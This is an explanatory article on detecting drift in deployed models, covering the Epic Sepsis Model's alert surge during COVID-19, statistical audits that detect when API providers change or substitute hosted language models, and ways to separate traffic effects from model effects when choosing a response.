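Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 on the risk of developing sepsis within six hours. According to Karandeep Singh, who heads the University of Michigan's committee on clinical AI, the university's hospital alerts its staff at a score of 6, and many other institutions use 5 or 6 (*Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, University of Michigan).

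Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected the model's scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They applied an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the weeks to the hospitals' first COVID-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
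|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts a day. They had cancelled elective operations, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The cancellations can explain only part of the rise in alerts per patient. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the other 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts a day as before, a rate of 14.4%. The additional 410 alerts a day came from patients who were sicker than the hospitals' usual ones, or whom the model at least scored as sicker.

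One week after the first case, the weekly number of alerts was still ordinary, but the share of patients with an alert was already higher than in any of the previous nine weeks. A monitor that tracked the share could have raised an alarm a week earlier than one that tracked the count.

At Michigan, nurses gave the warning when they reported more sepsis alerts than they could handle. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls the alerts spurious and blames a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be real drift, because the same temperature was now weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis.

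Wong and colleagues, whose study appeared four months later, are more cautious, although the two papers share an author, Karandeep Singh. They write that sicker patients can explain the higher share of alerts. They did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study does not show how many of the extra alerts were false.

The model's earlier record gives a rough range for the share of alerts that were correct. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of the patients the model flagged in almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 had sepsis. If that share applied to the original 953 daily alerts, about 114 of them were correct. Three weeks after the first case, 8% of alerts were correct if the 410 additional alerts were all false, and 38% if they were all correct. The alert counts are consistent with both figures, and the true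 share could be below 8% if bacterial sepsis became rarer as the wards emptied. The range is also rough because the 12% was measured over whole hospital stays, not days.

A low share of correct alerts is normal for a rare condition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports about six false alerts for every true one in a test on 31,951 hospital stays. Even a correct alert may not have helped much in 2020. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and that it may not suit a patient with COVID-19.

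Pausing the alerts was a blunt measure, but the hospital could do it without knowing the cause. It probably did little harm, because the model had rarely found sepsis that clinicians had missed, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Raising the threshold until the share of patients setting off an alert returned to 9.4% would have cut the daily total across the 24 hospitals from 1,363 to about 620, far fewer than before the pandemic. That would have been reasonable if the extra alerts were false, but if the patients really were at greater risk, staff would have lost hundreds of useful warnings a day.

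### Testing a hosted language model for changes

A company that uses a hosted language model sends text to the provider's API and gets text back. It can't inspect the model, and the provider can change what runs under the same model name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In *version drift*, the model stays the same but the provider delivers it differently, for instance with less precise arithmetic. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or removes the model. Neither is concept drift, just as a bank's own release isn't.

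The customer can send exactly the same prompts again, so if the distribution of answers changes, the inputs are not the reason. A single pair of answers proves little, however, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare two samples of answers using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the kernel distance that also compares whole rows of payment data:

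1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect an average of ten answers to each from the API.
2. Collect as many answers from a reference, such as the weights that the developer published or the same API at an earlier date.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token, a word or part of a word.
4. Calculate the MMD, using these counts as the similarities.
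5. Raise an alarm if the result is higher than, say, 95% of the results from pairs of samples that both come from the reference.

If each word is one token, "the red fox ran" and "the red dog ran" agree at three of four positions. Counting matching positions is crude, since one inserted word shifts everything after it. But it works with few samples, where a test that counts only identical answers might find none.

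In simulations with answers of up to 50 tokens, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was trying to detect watermarked models, whose word choice carries a hidden mark, and *quantized* models, whose weights the provider stores with fewer digits to save money. It had much less power against the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test detected further training on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the prompts were encyclopedia text. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, and detected about three quarters of swaps between closely related versions of Meta's Llama.

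In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 *endpoints*, each one company's hosted version of one model. Nine companies offered four Llama models between them. Each audit cost less than a dollar. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven failed, while a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce less than one failure on average. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

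A pass is weaker evidence than a failure because the audit compared characters instead of tokens, which reduced the test's power. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applies the same test to unofficial resellers, warns against treating a pass as proof that a provider serves the right model. A failure doesn't prove that the answers are worse, since the measured distance accounted for only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on coding problems.

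### What the audits of 2025 and 2026 found

Outsiders can now detect changes to a hosted model for a few cents or dollars a year, but they often can't learn the cause. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that hourly checks would cost $146 a year per endpoint with Gao and colleagues' test, and 14 cents with its own method. Every hour, this method sends the letter "x", asks for a single token, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which show how strongly the model favoured each one. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter provided these log probabilities.

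The method compares the average log probabilities in two adjacent windows of 24 readings. It reports a change when the distance between them exceeds a fixed minimum and is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. In more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The true number may be higher. The recent average covers 100 readings, and a change inflates both that average and the standard deviation, so a second change within about four days could go unnoticed. A release causes the same contamination problem in SAMM.

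The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. At temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, a model returns its highest-scoring token. For some prompts, two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, and repeated requests return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. A public changelog explained one of them. The hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different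 model. Changes can also be accidental. The paper mentions faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, goes further and tries to identify the model. Parikh sends requests for one-word answers, such as "Name a sound", and finds the model most likely to have given those answers. With forty answers, the method picks the right model from 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter. Answers from 22 endpoints differed measurably from other providers' answers for the same model, but 92 of the 96 endpoints still matched their advertised model.

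For the four mismatches, Parikh repeated the test under other conditions:

- An endpoint that claimed to serve Llama 4 Maverick identified itself as Google's Gemma 4, and its bills showed Gemma's token counts. The provider replied that it served Meta's official version, but did not address the token counts. The endpoint was gone from OpenRouter six days after Parikh reported it.
- An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 resembled the older Kimi K2. When Parikh switched off the reasoning step at other providers of K2.5, three of them also resembled K2, so a different setting probably explains the mismatch.
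- The causes of the other two remain unknown. One of these endpoints belongs to the model's own developer, which may have served a newer release under the old name.

One confirmed substitution in 96 endpoints is a low rate, but it comes from a single marketplace. *KBF* (2026) reports that 12 of 42 endpoints on eleven reseller platforms were suspicious. Ten of the 12 claimed to serve one of two expensive Claude models, where a cheaper substitute would save the reseller the most money. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found differences at all six third-party routes it tested and none at the official one, but it used only 12 prompts. Neither result proves that every flagged endpoint or route served a substitute model.

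Honest providers can fail such tests too. Many add a system prompt, instructions that the model reads before the user's text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that these prompts can make a test wrongly indicate that the provider replaced the model. Under an added prompt, Gao and colleagues' test rejected honest models 67% of the time, according to Parikh's summary of that work. Wang and colleagues instead compare which software tools a model selects, because added prompts affect this less. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the claimed model. Sending some requests to a cheaper model produces a few such outliers, whereas a different legitimate setting tends to shift all the answers together.

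Documentation is rarely enough to tell whether a hosted model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that offer their own models. All nine had versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin to one fixed version. Two listed the version each general name currently referred to. The general name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the running model was the one described in its safety report. The hosting company Replicate came closest by computing an identifier from the contents of each deployment, which an evaluator can use to check later that nothing has changed.

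### Scoring old and new traffic with both models

When both versions of a model are available, a team can separate the causes directly. It takes one sample of cases from before the change and one from after it, runs both models on both samples, and applies the same decision threshold throughout. Shadow scoring can supply the new model's results on live traffic. Suppose a fraud team finds these shares of flagged payments:

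| | Old traffic | New traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| New model | 2.0% | 2.9% |

An ordinary dashboard would show only the rise from 1.0% to 2.9%, which is 1.9 percentage points. The four shares split it into three parts:

- The *traffic effect* is 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4 points, the rise that would have occurred with the old model.
- The *model effect* is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 point, the rise that would have occurred with the old traffic.
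- The *interaction* is 2.9 − 1.4 − 2.0 + 1.0 = 0.5 points, which neither change would have produced alone.

An interaction can mean that the new model reacts to something in the new traffic that the old model ignored. Before looking for it, the team should check whether the two effects simply multiply. The new traffic multiplied the old model's share of flagged payments by 1.4, and the new model doubled the share on old traffic. If the effects multiply, the new model should flag 2.8% of the new traffic, which is 0.1 points below the observed 2.9%. With 10,000 payments per sample, chance alone typically moves a share of 2.9% by about 0.17 points, so there is nothing to investigate. If the observed share were 5%, the team should examine the payments that only the new model flags.

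The totals also don't show how many decisions changed. *RADE* (2026) recommends measuring the share of identical requests on which two versions produce different outcomes. On the old traffic, this share could range from 1.0%, if the new model flags every payment that the old one flagged, to 3.0%, if they flag no payments in common. For a language model, the customer should also measure how often one version produces different outcomes for identical requests, because some of the differences between versions are random.

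The comparison uses only scores, so it can't reveal real drift. Suppose a hospital had kept a copy of the sepsis model from January 2020 and found that it gave the same scores as the current one. The hospital could then have ruled out an unnoticed update from Epic and attributed the whole rise in alerts to the traffic, but it would still have had to review patients' outcomes to learn whether the alerts were correct.

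A traffic effect can also come from how a hospital records its data. Finlayson and colleagues warn that routine updates to medical-records software can change the definition of a variable. The team can check for this by processing some old cases with the new software and seeing whether the model's inputs change.

A customer of a hosted model may no longer have access to the old version. If the customer stored the old model's answers to a fixed set of requests, it has the 1.0% and can still measure the new model's 2.0% on those requests and 2.9% on current traffic. The model effect is still 1.0 point, but the other 0.9 points combine the traffic effect with the interaction. Separating those two requires running the old model on current traffic, so a pinned old version must stay available for some time after the new one appears.

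### Choosing a response

The right response depends on which effect is large and whether the team can explain it:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Model effect after a known release | Check which cases the new model flags, then reset the thresholds or remap the scores |
| Model effect without a known release | Return to a pinned version if possible, ask the provider, and test the model again before relying on it |
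| Traffic effect from faulty data | Repair the data feed and score the affected cases again |
| Traffic effect from new kinds of cases | Keep the thresholds, have people label a sample, and retrain the model if it makes more mistakes |
| Large interaction | Examine the new cases on which the two models disagree |

If new cases produce more alerts than staff can handle, a hospital may need to pause them, as Michigan did. For hosted models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block an update until someone has reviewed it. This works well when the customer decides when to switch versions. If the provider changes the model under the same name, the customer can only run the checks after the change.

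A threshold reset is safe after a verified release because the team knows which part of the change to remove. In the fraud example, the team can raise the decision threshold until the new model flags 1.0% of the *old* traffic. If the ratio between the two samples stays the same, the model will flag about 1.45% of the new traffic, so the traffic effect remains visible. Setting the threshold to flag 1.0% of the *new* traffic would also remove that effect and, like refitting a quantile map to recent traffic, could hide an attack. For the drift monitor, the team can fill the reference window with the new model's scores on old traffic.

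After an unexplained change, the team doesn't know which part to remove, and a reset could make a broken data feed or an attack part of the reference. It is safer to keep the old reference window and its alarm until someone finds the cause. The team can also run a second monitor, with a reference window that starts after the change, to detect any new problems during the investigation.
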